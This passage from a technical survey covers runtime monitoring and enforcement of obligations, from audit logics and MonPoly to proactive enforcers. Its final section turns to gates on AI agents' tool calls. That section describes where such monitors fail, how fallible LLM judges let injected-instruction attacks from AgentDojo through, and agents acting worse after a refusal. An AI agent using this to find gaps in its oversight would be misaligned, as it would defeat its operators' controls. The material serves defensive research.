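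Establishing deletion is also hard for the auditor, because a search that finds no copy doesn't prove that there isn't one. Pretschner and colleagues suggest weakening the duty until some part of it becomes observable. For instance, an auditor may be able to show that a machine executed the delete command, even if nobody can show that the data is gone. They add that any violation of the weaker duty must also violate the original one. If the command never ran, the contractor hasn't deleted the file, but he may still have a backup even if it did. A monitor for the weaker duty therefore misses some violations but never flags anyone who has complied.

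The signed report fails this condition. A contractor who deletes the file but forgets to send the report has done what the company wanted, yet the monitor records a missed deadline. The company therefore has to make sending the report a separate duty, which the contractor accepts before receiving the file.

A duty such as "do not pass the data on" is hard to audit, because the company would have to examine everyone who might have received a copy. Watermarks can help to trace a copy, but only if it turns up later. For duties that the provider can neither control nor observe in any form, Pretschner and colleagues see no option except to get a commitment from the recipient and perhaps send a reminder.

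### Justifying actions on demand

Cederquist, Corin and colleagues did without a blocking monitor in *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (2005). Their system is meant for settings where data passes between many organisations and no trusted component can approve each access. Everyone can act immediately, but an authority may later ask them to prove that they were allowed to.

To be ready for such a question, people keep a log. Each entry records an action, the conditions that held at the time, and the obligations attached to it. In one example, a policy allows anyone over 21 to drink alcohol if they pay 10 dollars each time. Alice first logs her payment. When she drinks a beer, she logs the drink with a reference to the payment and certified statements that she is over 21 and that beer is alcoholic. She can't cite the same payment for a second beer, because the policy requires a separate payment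 for each drink.

An authority that audits Alice looks at the actions it has evidence for, from her log or from other people who saw them. For each action that needs permission, Alice must supply a formal proof that the policy allowed it, using only the conditions and obligations she logged. The authority checks the proof, and also checks that she has carried out and logged every obligation whose time limit has passed. If she promised to pay within a day, the payment must be in her log once that day is over. A promise with no time limit would never expire, so an audit could never count it against her.

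Logging is voluntary, but an agent that doesn't log may be unable to prove later that it followed the policy. If a policy allows an action only between 4:00 and 4:30 p.m., for example, an agent that acted at 4:10 and logged nothing can't prove when it acted. Cederquist and colleagues describe a strategy that passes every audit. Before acting, the agent checks that a proof of permission exists. It then performs and logs any obligations the proof relies on, and logs the action with them.

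An audit can spread to other people. If Bob justifies reading a file by showing that Alice gave him permission, the responsibility moves to Alice, who must prove that she was entitled to give it. Cederquist and colleagues give an algorithm that follows such chains and show that it always finishes.

An authority can ask only about actions it knows of, which is a serious gap in the system. Someone who secretly reads a file without logging it escapes detection unless another person saw it. Cederquist and colleagues accept this and describe the checking as "best-effort". They implemented the proof system and the proof checker in Twelf, a tool for writing and checking formal proofs, but did not implement the secure logs or the communication of policies between agents.

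The strategy for passing audits would suit an AI agent whose permissions and duties are explicit, since the agent can look for the proof before it acts. The strategy helps less with the rule about reporting faults, because nobody certified at the time whether a strange line in a log was a fault. The agent and the auditor may therefore disagree about whether there was a duty to report it.

### A monitor for usage control

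Two years later, *Monitors for Usage Control* (Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, 2007) described a working program that checks for violations as they happen. A signalling mechanism on the recipient's side reports what the recipient does with the data, and an obligation monitor on the provider's side evaluates these signals. If the monitor's verdict is "violated", it triggers the penalty. It stops monitoring an obligation once it reaches a final verdict, whether or not that verdict is "violated".

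The monitor turns each obligation into an automaton with timers. The recipient has violated the obligation if the automaton has no transition for the latest event, and has fulfilled it if the automaton reaches a special final state. The group added counters for rules such as "play this film at most five times" and direct support for rules such as "send this document only to these two people". In ordinary temporal logic, the document rule has to be written as a separate ban for each other person, and the list of bans grows whenever someone new joins the system.

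They wrote a prototype in Java and tested it on a laptop-class computer with a 1.6 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory. It monitored 1,000 obligations at once while signals arrived every 150 milliseconds on average, and it processed each signal in under 100 milliseconds. They hadn't optimised the code and didn't present this as a full performance measurement, but the result suggests that computing power wasn't the main obstacle, even in 2007.

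The prototype's verdicts are reliable only if the signals match what the recipient really does, come from a mechanism nobody has tampered with, and reach the provider unaltered. Guaranteeing this is the harder problem, and Hilty and colleagues left it outside the scope of their work. For unreliable connections, they proposed running the monitor on the recipient's machine and having it report violations whenever it goes online. This makes the provider even more dependent on software that the recipient could try to alter.

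### Checking a log with MonPoly

The port rule, as stated so far, needs a separate copy for each port. That is awkward for ports and hopeless for files or customers, whose names nobody knows in advance. Metric first-order temporal logic removes the need for copies by adding two things to temporal logic. "Metric" means that operators can carry time limits in real units, and "first-order" means that formulas can contain variables that stand for data. With time in minutes, one formula covers every port:

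G ∀p (open(p) → F[0,30] close(p))

For every port p, whenever the agent opens p, it closes the same p between 0 and 30 minutes later.

MonPoly, a program that David Basin's group at ETH Zurich released in 2011, checks such formulas against a log of time-stamped events. It doesn't try to confirm the rule. It takes the part after "always", negates it, and looks for values that make the result true at some entry in the log:

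open(p) ∧ ¬F[0,30] close(p)

Each p that fits is a port that the agent opened and didn't close in time. The table shows a short log.

| Time | Log entry | Openings with no *close* yet | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | open(22) | 22 | None |
| 10:05 | open(443) | 22, 443 | None |
| 10:20 | close(22) | 443 | None |
| 10:35 | test(443) | 443 | None |
| 10:41 | open(22) | 443, 22 | Port 443, opened at 10:05 |
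| 10:50 | close(443) | 22 | None |

At 10:35 the monitor can't yet report port 443, because the limit includes that minute and the next entry might be a *close* with the same time stamp. It can report the port at 10:41, and the *close* at 10:50 comes too late to change the verdict. When the log ends, the second opening of port 22 is nine minutes old and still undecided.

The violation became final just after 10:35, but the monitor detected it six minutes later because nothing was written to the log in between. MonPoly tracks time only through the time stamps of new entries. If the agent hangs and no other program writes to the log, the monitor cannot detect a missed deadline until a new entry arrives. A company that wants prompt alarms needs a separate process that writes an entry every minute or so.

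MonPoly accepts only some formulas. Apart from the "always" at the front, every operator about the future must have a time limit, so MonPoly rejects the original port rule. Operators about the past need no limit, because the past is already in the log. The formula must also have a finite set of answers. For example, "p is not closed" alone is true of every port that doesn't appear in the log, but adding the condition "the agent opened p" limits the answers to ports in the log.

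Variables also make it possible to say whom a report has to reach. Suppose the agent must report each fault f within 10 minutes to an engineer e who is on shift. Writing S for "since", the rule is

G ∀f (fault(f) → F[0,10] ∃e (report(f, e) ∧ (¬leaves(e) S arrives(e))))

The last part holds if e has arrived at some time and hasn't left since, so a report to an engineer who went home an hour ago doesn't satisfy the rule. The monitor can check all of this from the log, but a blank message to the right engineer would still pass.

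### What penalties achieve

A verdict changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Pretschner and colleagues use the term "compensation" for a rule of the form "if a violation is detected, take this action". The action may repair the damage, penalise the violator or begin legal proceedings. They compare it to a red-light camera, which can't stop a driver from running the light but lets the police fine the driver afterwards.

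Researchers disagree about whether to call this enforcement. Hilty and colleagues do, while noting that they use the word more broadly than Schneider does. In *Enforceability vs. Accountability in Electronic Policies* (2005), Breaux, Antón and colleagues call a policy enforceable only if some mechanism constrains or compels people in advance, and merely accountable if a mechanism determines afterwards whether they complied. They point out that by the time anyone imposes a penalty, the system is already in an undesirable state. The narrower usage seems better for obligations because it doesn't suggest that a company with a good audit procedure can rely on its ports being closed.

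How much the difference matters depends on the harm. One of their examples is a disk quota in a file system that can't check the quota before each write. A separate mechanism withdraws a user's write permission when he exceeds the quota and restores it when he has deleted enough. The excess does little damage and is easy to undo, so detecting and penalizing it works nearly as well as preventing it. The same is true of a port that stays open ten minutes too long if nobody connects to it.

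If someone connects and copies the payroll database, closing the port and penalising the operator won't get the data back. A penalty can then help only by deterring people who know about it beforehand. Suppose a contractor would gain 1,000 euros by keeping a file, and the company audits one contractor in ten. A contractor who cares only about money will delete the file only if the penalty exceeds 10,000 euros. If the most he can lose is a contract worth 5,000 euros, the company has to audit more than one in five. This assumes that every audit of a guilty contractor finds the file. When harm can't be undone, it may be safer to refuse the trigger, in this case by not sending the file.

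Deterrence also requires a violator who has something to lose. The penalties that Hilty and colleagues list are a reduced level of service, a lower trust rating and legal action. None of them affects a program that has hung. An AI agent whose session has ended makes no more requests for the monitor to refuse, and a low rating has no effect if the next session starts under a new account. Breaux and colleagues give limiting further damage as one purpose of penalties. Withdrawing the agent's permissions can still do that, because containment doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

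Breaux and colleagues assign the duty to someone who can be held to it. In their policy model, when a policy requires something of a software system, the system's owner is responsible for making it happen. The owner can delegate the work but remains accountable for the result. For the server agent, the owner would be the company or team that runs it, which can pay a fine, change the agent's instructions or take it out of service. They also recommend keeping records of violations, since a duty that people or programs often neglect may be worth redesigning so that a mechanism can enforce it in advance.

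## Deadlines that pass by themselves, and monitors that act first (2012 to 2025)

Audits and penalties apply only after the port has stayed open too long. A blocking monitor is present before then, but it can't enforce "close the port within 30 minutes" because the rule is finally broken by a clock tick, which the monitor can't block. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out enforcement here, since the rule is a safety property as long as the clock keeps running. In 2012, Basin and colleagues added the monitor's inability to block clock ticks to the theory.

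### Actions that a monitor can only observe

They divide actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by refusing them or halting the program, and observable-only ones, which it can detect but not prevent. Clock ticks are observable-only for every monitor, and administrators' changes are observable-only for most. For example, when a manager gives an employee a new role, the monitor on a file server can't stop the appointment, but it can detect the change and take it into account at the employee's next request.

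Which actions are controllable depends on where the monitor is placed. The action *open* is controllable if the agent can reach the firewall only through the monitor. If the monitor only reads the firewall's log, *open* is observable-only, and the monitor can't even block the trigger.

Basin and colleagues compare a rule that bans logins for three time units after a failure with one that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. The port rule with its deadline has the same form as the delivery rule.

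| | No login for three minutes after a failure | Close the port within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the clock | *fail* | *open* |
| Example of a trace that has just broken the rule | *fail, tick, login* | *open* and 31 ticks |
| Last action of that trace | *login* (controllable) | *tick* (observable-only) |
| Safety property, if the clock keeps running | Yes | Yes |
| Can a blocking monitor enforce it? | Yes | No |

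The login rule gives the monitor an action to block. When the monitor observes a failure, it counts the ticks and blocks every login until enough have passed. In the formal version, a login after exactly three ticks is still too early, presumably because if the failure comes just before a tick, the third tick comes little more than two minutes later.

Suppose an agent under the port rule opens the port and then hangs. After 30 ticks, a transparent monitor must still accept the trace, because the agent could close the port before the next tick. The monitor can't prevent the 31st tick. Halting the agent in minute 29 doesn't help, since a halted agent can't close the port. A blocking monitor can therefore enforce a minimum wait but not a maximum one.

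### A stricter definition of safety

To tell such rules apart, Basin and colleagues generalise the definition of safety. Let U be the set of traces that can occur, which here means the infinite traces in which time never stops, together with their finite prefixes. Let O be the set of observable-only actions, and write Σ\*·O for the finite traces that end in one of them. The rule P then has to satisfy

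∀σ ∈ U: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σ[..i] ∉ Σ\*·O and ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P ∩ U

The condition is that every violating trace has a bad prefix that doesn't end in an observable-only action. The trace *fail, tick, login* meets it, because the whole trace is a bad prefix and ends in *login*. The trace consisting of *open* and 31 ticks does not meet it, because its only bad prefix is the whole trace, which ends in a tick, an observable-only action.

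This definition replaces ordinary safety in the necessary and sufficient conditions given earlier for a monitor that can prevent every action. The other two conditions, on the empty trace and on recognising the start of a compliant trace, stay the same. (The theorem also assumes that an algorithm can recognise the finite traces in U.)

Whether a company can check a rule in advance depends on how it writes the rule down.

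| Form of the rule | Can an algorithm determine whether a blocking monitor could enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Finite-state automaton | Yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| Temporal logic without time limits | Yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| Temporal logic with time limits | Yes (EXPSPACE-complete) |
| Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack | No |

A PSPACE-complete problem needs memory that grows polynomially with the length of the rule, though the known algorithms can take exponential time. An EXPSPACE-complete problem can need exponentially more memory. Time limits make the problem harder because they are short to write, but the algorithm has to expand them into single ticks. A limit of a million ticks, for example, takes only seven digits to write. For the three forms with a "yes", the proofs also show how to build the monitor.

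If the automaton is deterministic, the check is a search for a state that complies with the rule but from which an observable-only action leads to a violation. The automaton for the port rule has such a state, in which the port has been open for 30 minutes.

The same problem can arise without a clock. Suppose that after any failure, the agent must undo its steps in reverse order before it does anything else. This rule requires a stack. If a disk fails after the agent has opened a port and started a test, the agent must stop the test and then close the port. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but a real monitor can't, because a second disk may fail after the agent has stopped the test but before it has closed the port.

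### Deriving the missing action from the rule

All of this applies to monitors that can only refuse actions. A monitor with permission to close the port itself has 30 minutes to do so. This is called proactive enforcement: the monitor causes the required action without waiting for the agent. From here on, "enforcer" means a monitor that can cause actions as well as prevent them.

In older systems, whoever wrote the policy also had to write the remedy, the action the enforcer should cause, and it usually ran after the violation as compensation. *In the Nick of Time* (2016), by Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, describes how to derive the remedy from the policy itself and carry it out with functions the target system already has. For the port, that function is the firewall's *close* command.

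The policies are timed dynamic condition response (DCR) processes, which consist of events and relations between them. A condition relation allows one event only after another, so it can express a provision. A response relation requires one event to follow another within a given time, so it can express an obligation. The state of the process contains every pending duty and the time left to fulfil it.

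Suppose that the port policy has one relation of each type:

- Response: after *open*, *close* must follow within 30 minutes.
- Condition: *close* may occur only after *stop test*.

The agent opens the port, starts a test and hangs. The enforcer then proceeds as follows.

| Minute | Pending duty | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *close* within 30 minutes | Nothing |
| 1 | *close* within 29 minutes | Nothing |
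| 29 | *close* within 1 minute | Nothing |
| 30, just before the next tick | *close* now | Causes *stop test*, then *close* |
| 31 | None | Nothing |

Causing *close* alone would violate the condition, so the enforcer has to work out a sequence of actions. *In the Nick of Time* includes an algorithm that computes this sequence from the current state. The enforcer waits until the last minute to leave the agent as much time as the rule allows. An enforcer that closed the port after ten minutes would interrupt agents that were going to comply.

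For some DCR policies, no enforcer can guarantee compliance. For example, if *stop test* needs an engineer's approval, the enforcer can't cause *stop test*, and it can't cause *close* when the deadline arrives either. The company would have to obtain the approval before the agent opens the port. An algorithm can decide whether an enforcer exists for a given DCR policy. A faster test runs in polynomial time, but a policy that fails it may still be enforceable. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) later published a longer version that illustrates the same principles with finite automata.

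### Commands just before a tick

DCR policies represent only whether each event happens, so every port needs its own copy of the rule. In 2024, Hublet, Lima and colleagues removed this restriction in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* by using metric first-order temporal logic, the logic MonPoly uses, which has variables and time limits.

Their enforcer works with three kinds of event. It can prevent suppressible events, make causable events happen, and do neither with only-observable ones. It can intervene at three moments:

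- before a suppressible action takes effect, when it can suppress the action and cause others
- after an action that it couldn't suppress, when it can only cause others
- just before each clock tick, when it can cause actions even if the system has done nothing.

Commands at the first two moments are reactive, since they respond to something the system does, while commands before a tick are proactive. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a company on day 10 to delete a piece of data, which the company must do within 30 days, and the system records nothing further until day 50. A purely reactive enforcer could not act again until day 50, ten days too late. The proactive enforcer issues the deletion on day 40.

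A type checker first determines whether the enforcer can enforce a rule. For a rule of the form "whenever A, then B", the enforcer only needs to be able to suppress A or cause B. If B has to happen "eventually", the checker also requires a deadline, because otherwise the enforcer could postpone B at every tick and never cause it. Hublet and colleagues considered letting the enforcer choose a finite time, but decided that the rule's author could just as well specify it.

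An enforcer for the port rule without a deadline can therefore be sound but not transparent. If it closes every port after 30 minutes, no port stays open forever, but it interrupts an agent that would have closed its port after 40. The paper proves that only safety properties have transparent enforcers in this model, for much the same reason that Ligatti and colleagues gave for halting monitors. The edit automaton avoided this limit by holding actions back, which the 2024 model doesn't allow.

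Once a rule has passed the checker, the enforcer keeps a set of pending duties and goes through the same steps at every event and every tick:

1. It combines the standing rule and the pending duties into one formula about the present moment.
2. It checks which parts of the formula already hold, for instance because the agent has just closed the port.
3. For a part that can wait, it stores a new duty with less time left.
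4. For a part that can't wait, it causes or suppresses an event.
5. It repeats the check, because an event it has caused may bring another duty into force, and stops when nothing changes.

The algorithm doesn't rely on future events to satisfy a rule, so it sometimes enforces more than the rule requires. For example, a rule might say "after a fault, either restart the service at once or report the fault at some later time". When a fault occurs, the enforcer can't predict whether a report will follow, so it restarts the service immediately if it can, even though an agent that reported the fault the next day would also have complied.

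### Tests on recorded logs

Hublet and colleagues implemented the 2024 algorithm in a tool called WhyEnf and tested it on privacy rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, using a real system's log of 5,630 events over 515 days. One rule requires consent or another legal ground before the system uses someone's data. Others require the system, within 30 days of a request, to delete the data and notify everyone it had shared the data with. WhyEnf enforced five of the seven rules the paper lists. A monitor can't check the other two, which require the system to "eventually" use the data it collects and "eventually" delete it, with no deadline.

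The log contains 699 events in which the system collected data and none in which it informed a user, so the enforcer itself would have to send every notice that the information rule requires.

A year later, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues presented a successor called EnfGuard, which also supports calculations such as counting events or computing an average. They tested it on 39 policies covering the same privacy rules, data from a Nokia research campaign, a large blockchain platform, and fraud and outlier detection. They compared it with WhyEnf, MonPoly and EnfPoly. EnfPoly, from *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), can cause and suppress actions, but only in response to events.

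| Tool | What it does | Policies supported, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly | Reactive enforcement, rules about the past only | 7 |
| WhyEnf | Proactive enforcement | 17 |
| EnfGuard | Proactive enforcement with calculations | 39 |
| MonPoly | Detection only | 31 |

To measure speed, they replayed each log faster and faster until the tool's longest delay exceeded the interval between two time stamps. For three of the policies, the table gives the highest rate at which each tool kept up and its longest delay at that rate.

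| Policy | EnfGuard | WhyEnf | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 30 days of a request | 3,238 events/s, 2 ms | 3,238 events/s, 1 ms | 6,934 events/s, 1 ms |
| The largest of the six privacy formulas | 810 events/s, 3 ms | 25 events/s, 110 ms | 3,465 events/s, 1 ms |
| Raise an alert about unusual reboots | 160 events/s, 32 ms | Not supported | Not supported |

In their summary, Hublet and colleagues describe EnfGuard as 1.5 to 30 times faster than WhyEnf on the privacy rules, but the two were equally fast on the deletion rule, which is the closest to the port rule. EnfGuard's longest delay was under 100 milliseconds for all but five of the 39 policies. For four of those five, it was between 102 and 392 milliseconds. On the fifth, EnfGuard couldn't keep up with the log in real time. Even a delay of 392 milliseconds would be negligible for a port with a 30-minute limit.

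WhyEnf gave incorrect results on two of the Nokia policies. Its algorithm has a soundness proof, but the proof doesn't cover the code. The 2025 tests replayed recorded logs, so the delays don't include the time a live system would need to carry out a command.

### What the enforcer needs in order to act

An enforcer that closes ports needs permission to close them. Ribeiro and Ferreira's objection to engines that carry out duties applies here, since an attacker who takes over the enforcer gets all its permissions. The company can limit the damage by giving the enforcer permission to close ports but not to open them.

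The enforcer also needs the number of the port to close. The 2024 type checker guarantees that this is available by accepting such a rule only if every value the enforcer needs appears in the current event or an earlier one. In the port rule, the number comes from *open(22)*. If the agent opens a port by running a script, and the log entry records only that the script ran, the enforcer has no port number to put in the *close* command.

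Then the command has to work. Hublet, Basin and colleagues, in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, describe this as a job for the developers who connect the system to the enforcer. They have to make sure that each action of the system reports the right event, and that the enforcer's commands really change what the system does. Timing matters as well. The interval t between two ticks has to satisfy

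t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E

where δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report its events and process the enforcer's reply, δ_C is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the enforcer's longest delay. With 200, 50 and 20 milliseconds, for example, ticks must be more than 320 milliseconds apart, which one tick per minute easily satisfies.

The proofs assume that commands succeed. If an enforcer waits until minute 30 and the firewall doesn't respond, it has no time to try again. A cautious company would have the enforcer close the port after 25 minutes, and accept that this interrupts a few agents that would have complied. The enforcer should also run on a different machine from the agent, or one crash could stop both.

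An enforcer that acts once per tick can miss a violation between ticks, which hardly matters for ports but does for cars. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, simulate a cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front and issues commands at whole seconds. As with a deadline, time alone can break the rule, because a car already going too fast gets too close without any further command. At 9 seconds, their enforcer suppresses a command to accelerate, and at about 10.67 seconds, between ticks, it inserts a command to slow down.

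A duty can also conflict with a prohibition. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close each port within 30 minutes, and another forbids anyone from closing a port while a backup is using it. If a backup is still using the port at minute 30, the enforcer must cause *close* under one rule and suppress it under the other. The 2024 type checker lets the enforcer either cause or suppress each type of event, but not both, so it would reject a policy that needs both for *close*. The company has to decide which rule takes priority, for example by exempting ports that backups are using from the deadline or by letting the enforcer stop the backups.

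A duty could also create further duties without end. For example, if every alert required another alert with a higher number, one alert would set off infinitely many. EnfGuard's type checker rejects such rules by restricting the calculations that can feed into new events.

### Permissions that expire

The company can allow the port to be open for only 30 minutes, instead of making sure that someone closes it. When the time is up, the firewall stops accepting traffic on the port without anyone having to act.

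This turns the obligation into a provision. Let *packet(p)* stand for a piece of network traffic arriving at port p. The rule for the firewall is

G ∀p (packet(p) → (¬close(p) S[0,30] open(p)))

A packet may pass only if somebody opened the port within the last 30 minutes and nobody has closed it since. A blocking monitor can enforce this rule, although it couldn't enforce the duty to close the port, because the rule refers only to the past and can be broken only by letting a packet through, which the firewall can refuse to do. The rule has to cover every packet. If the firewall checks only new connections, one that starts in minute 29 can continue long after the 30 minutes are over.

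Permissions of this kind are common in other fields. In an example from the documentation of Canton Network, a blockchain platform, the owner of a coin offers it to someone else, who by default can accept at any time. The developer can add a check that makes acceptance fail after a fixed date, so the owner doesn't have to remember to withdraw the offer.

Lawmakers use the same idea against slow government agencies. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) argues that the US Congress should write more default rules that take effect if an agency hasn't acted in time. These rules set the outcome without forcing the agency to act.

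Like any deadline, this one can pass before the agent has finished, so a test that takes 40 minutes needs a second permission. If the agent can renew the permission by itself, a faulty loop could keep the port open indefinitely, so the company should limit the number of renewals or require an engineer to approve them. An agent that has hung completely won't keep the port open, because it doesn't renew the permission.

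Expiry works for duties that only undo something the company has granted, such as an open port, a temporary password or a lock on a shared file. It doesn't get a supplier paid or a fault reported.

### Reporting a fault on the agent's behalf

An enforcer can write a useful report if the fault has an exact definition. Hublet and colleagues give the example of data centres whose servers restart unexpectedly. The policy requires an alert whenever a standard statistical test identifies a centre's number of restarts in the last 30 minutes as an outlier among the centres. EnfGuard counts the restarts, runs the test and causes an alert that gives the centre's ID number in a fixed sentence, so an engineer knows which centre to check.

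The server agent is supposed to report faults that nobody has written a test for. If the agent doesn't recognise a strange line in a log as a fault, no *fault* event enters the trace, so the enforcer never registers a duty to report it. If the agent records the fault and then hangs, the enforcer can determine that a report is due within 10 minutes but not what it should contain.

When a rule requires an action but leaves its content open, the 2024 algorithm, as published, always fills in the value 0. Suppose the agent must send *report(f, x)*, with some text x, for every fault f. Any text satisfies this rule, so the enforcer complies by sending the engineer a report that contains only the fault's identifier and a zero.

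The type checker rejects the stricter rule from the discussion of MonPoly, which requires the report to reach an engineer who is on shift. To satisfy that rule, the enforcer might have to bring an engineer in to work. The company could instead define an event such as *alert the engineer on duty* and let the paging system identify the engineer.

The enforcer could also attach a consequence to silence, as a statutory hammer does. Suppose that the agent has to send an all-clear every hour, and the enforcer alerts the engineer on duty if none arrives. The enforcer doesn't have to judge whether there is a fault, because the alert means only that the agent on a certain server hasn't confirmed that all is well. This would catch an agent that has hung, but not one that has overlooked a fault and sends the all-clear anyway.

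A deadline for reports also shouldn't become a reason to refuse them. An engineer still needs a fault report that arrives in minute 11, even though an expired port permission should stop working in minute 31. A small software project, lambdasistemi, makes this choice explicitly in its documentation of a smart contract for reporting data breaches. The contract accepts notices after the deadline and marks them as late, so that the authorities can take the delay into account.

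## Blocking gates in front of AI agents' tool calls (2025 and 2026)

A proactive enforcer needs permission to act and a policy that specifies what to do. Many recent monitors for AI agents are simpler and only check each tool call an agent proposes, then allow or refuse it. They are therefore blocking monitors, though they are usually called gates or guardrails. Schneider's limit applies to them as it does to a firewall, and the way agents work rules out some of the usual workarounds.

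### Between the model and its tools

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool-using agent as a loop. A language model receives a prompt and produces text. If the text contains a tool call, the surrounding program extracts and executes the call, adds the result to the prompt, and runs the model again. If it contains no tool call, the session ends and the text goes to the user.

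The gate sits between extracting a tool call and executing it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, call this place the execution boundary, the last point at which a system can deny an action before it affects anything outside. They want the gate to check the final call, with every amount and recipient filled in, because the agent may have changed its plan since someone approved it. They add that no policy can guarantee that the gate is the agent's only route to the tool. That depends on how the company sets up its systems.

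Two features of this loop make the older theory harder to apply. Many effects, such as a sent email or payment, are permanent, so a monitor can't undo them as a transaction system would. The agent also needs the result of each call before it can choose the next one, so a monitor that holds a call back may stall the agent.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, formally models this situation. When the agent proposes an action, the gate must immediately allow it, block it or replace it with another. The gate bases its decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. Blocking commits an empty action, which has no outside effect and leaves nothing in the gate's history. Such a gate can't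 apply the earlier rule about logging a user's accesses after a refused attempt, because it has no record of the attempt.

Ray requires the gate to be sound and transparent. Under Ray's strict definition of transparency, if the agent's proposals comply with the rule, then after every step exactly the proposed actions must have taken effect, with none missing or late. This matches what Ligatti and colleagues called precise enforcement, although Ray calls such a gate "effective".

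Theorem 1 is about gates with a finite set of states, a few registers for storing data, and counters. Ray chose this design to match the policy languages that people use in practice. Such a gate can enforce a non-empty rule exactly when two conditions hold:

- the rule is a safety property
- an automaton of the same design can recognise the rule's good prefixes, meaning the finite traces that aren't bad.

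If the gate may be any computable procedure, the second condition becomes that some algorithm can recognise the good prefixes.

One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day. When the agent proposes a transfer, the gate adds the amount to the matching counter and blocks the transfer if the total would exceed the cap. A trusted clock has to supply the date, because an agent that could choose the date could escape the cap.

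The theorem assumes that the gate always receives true answers to its questions and that it is deterministic. Ray shows that a gate that sometimes decides at random still can't enforce anything beyond safety properties. The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no effect except to prevent it, so the formal model leaves out delays, repeated attempts, and anything the agent learns from being refused.

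Ray's proof that only safety properties are enforceable resembles the short proof for halting monitors, in which transparency forces the monitor to let a whole violation through. But the printed version mistakenly defines a gate as sound if the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix. The port rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound and transparent for it, and the theorem would be false. The proof avoids this conclusion only by assuming that the violating trace has a bad prefix, which is guaranteed only for safety properties. The argument works if soundness instead requires the trace itself to comply, as Ligatti and colleagues defined it.

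### Why the gate can't hold the payment

Ray states in Proposition 1 that gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata. The example is the rule that every *pay* must eventually be followed by a *confirm*. An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate cannot hold a payment, and none of its other options enforces the rule.

| Gate's decision on *pay* | Why it fails |
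|---|---|
| Allow it | The agent may never confirm, and the gate can't reverse the payment |
| Block it | An agent that would have confirmed in the next step loses a compliant payment |
| Replace it with a different action | This also changes a compliant trace |
| Replace it with an equivalent payment | The money is gone, as if the gate had allowed the original |

Buffering is unavailable because payments are irreversible and the agent needs their results to continue. Ray gives irreversibility as the reason, but an edit automaton never has to reverse a payment, since it holds the payment before it takes effect. If payments were reversible, a monitor could execute one, return the receipt number to the agent, and cancel the payment if no confirmation followed. Because payments are irreversible, the monitor would have to hold each one until it was confirmed, and would meanwhile have no result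 to give the agent. Ray's model represents this second difficulty by requiring the gate to decide immediately.

The comparison also holds the two monitors to different standards. The edit automaton may let a compliant payment through late, whereas the gate has to keep up with the agent step by step. Ray acknowledges that the proposition applies a different model to each kind of monitor. Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2003 that edit automata held to the gate's standard can also enforce only safety properties when the target may attempt any sequence of actions. The difference in what the two can enforce therefore comes from whether they may delay actions.

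A company can sometimes restore that permission by changing the tool. For example, a payment tool could return a receipt number at once but send the money only in the evening. The agent could then carry on, and a monitor could remove unconfirmed payments from the queue before they go out. This change gives the rule a deadline, but it doesn't help with an email that has to be sent immediately.

### When the gate has to rely on a judge

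Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 assume error-free answers. That is reasonable for questions such as "is this recipient on the approved list?" But a gate has to rely on a judge, often another language model, for questions such as "does this email contain personal data?" or "is this line in the log a fault?", and the judge is sometimes wrong. Ray treats fallible judges separately, with results that limit the probability of a violation but don't rule one out.

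Small errors add up over a long run. If a judge misses a fraction β of violations, independently each time, and the agent attempts H violations, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

With β = 0.01 and H = 100, this is about 63 per cent. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate calls. Ray measured this trade-off on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks containing hidden instructions meant to make an agent do harm. A small agent with a 7-billion-parameter model ran through 949 episodes without a gate, then again with each of two gates.

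| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but by blocking over three quarters of all calls. The other gate didn't reduce successful attacks by a statistically significant amount. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only with the gate in place. Ray attributes these 5 to changes in the agent's behaviour after a refusal. Theorem 1 doesn't account for such changes, so a gate that is perfect by its standard may still lead an agent to do something worse that the rules allow.

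Ray also studied whether policy authors could check in advance if a set of rules can ever block anything. No algorithm can determine this for every policy if the language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. An algorithm does exist for a restricted language in which counters only go up, which still covers transfer caps. Such a check would be useful for obligations, because the port rule never blocks a call if it has no deadline.

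### Agent-C and duties at the end of a session

Kamath and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a gate called Agent-C. Its policy language has five basic statements about tool calls, which policy writers can combine with "and", "or" and "not".

| Statement | Requirement | Type of rule | When Agent-C can find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | Safety | Before the call |
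| Before | A certain call must have come earlier | Safety | Before the call |
| Exists | A certain call must occur at some time | Liveness | At the end of the session |
| Seq | Two calls must occur in a given order | Liveness | At the end of the session |
| After | A certain call must come later | Liveness | At the end of the session |

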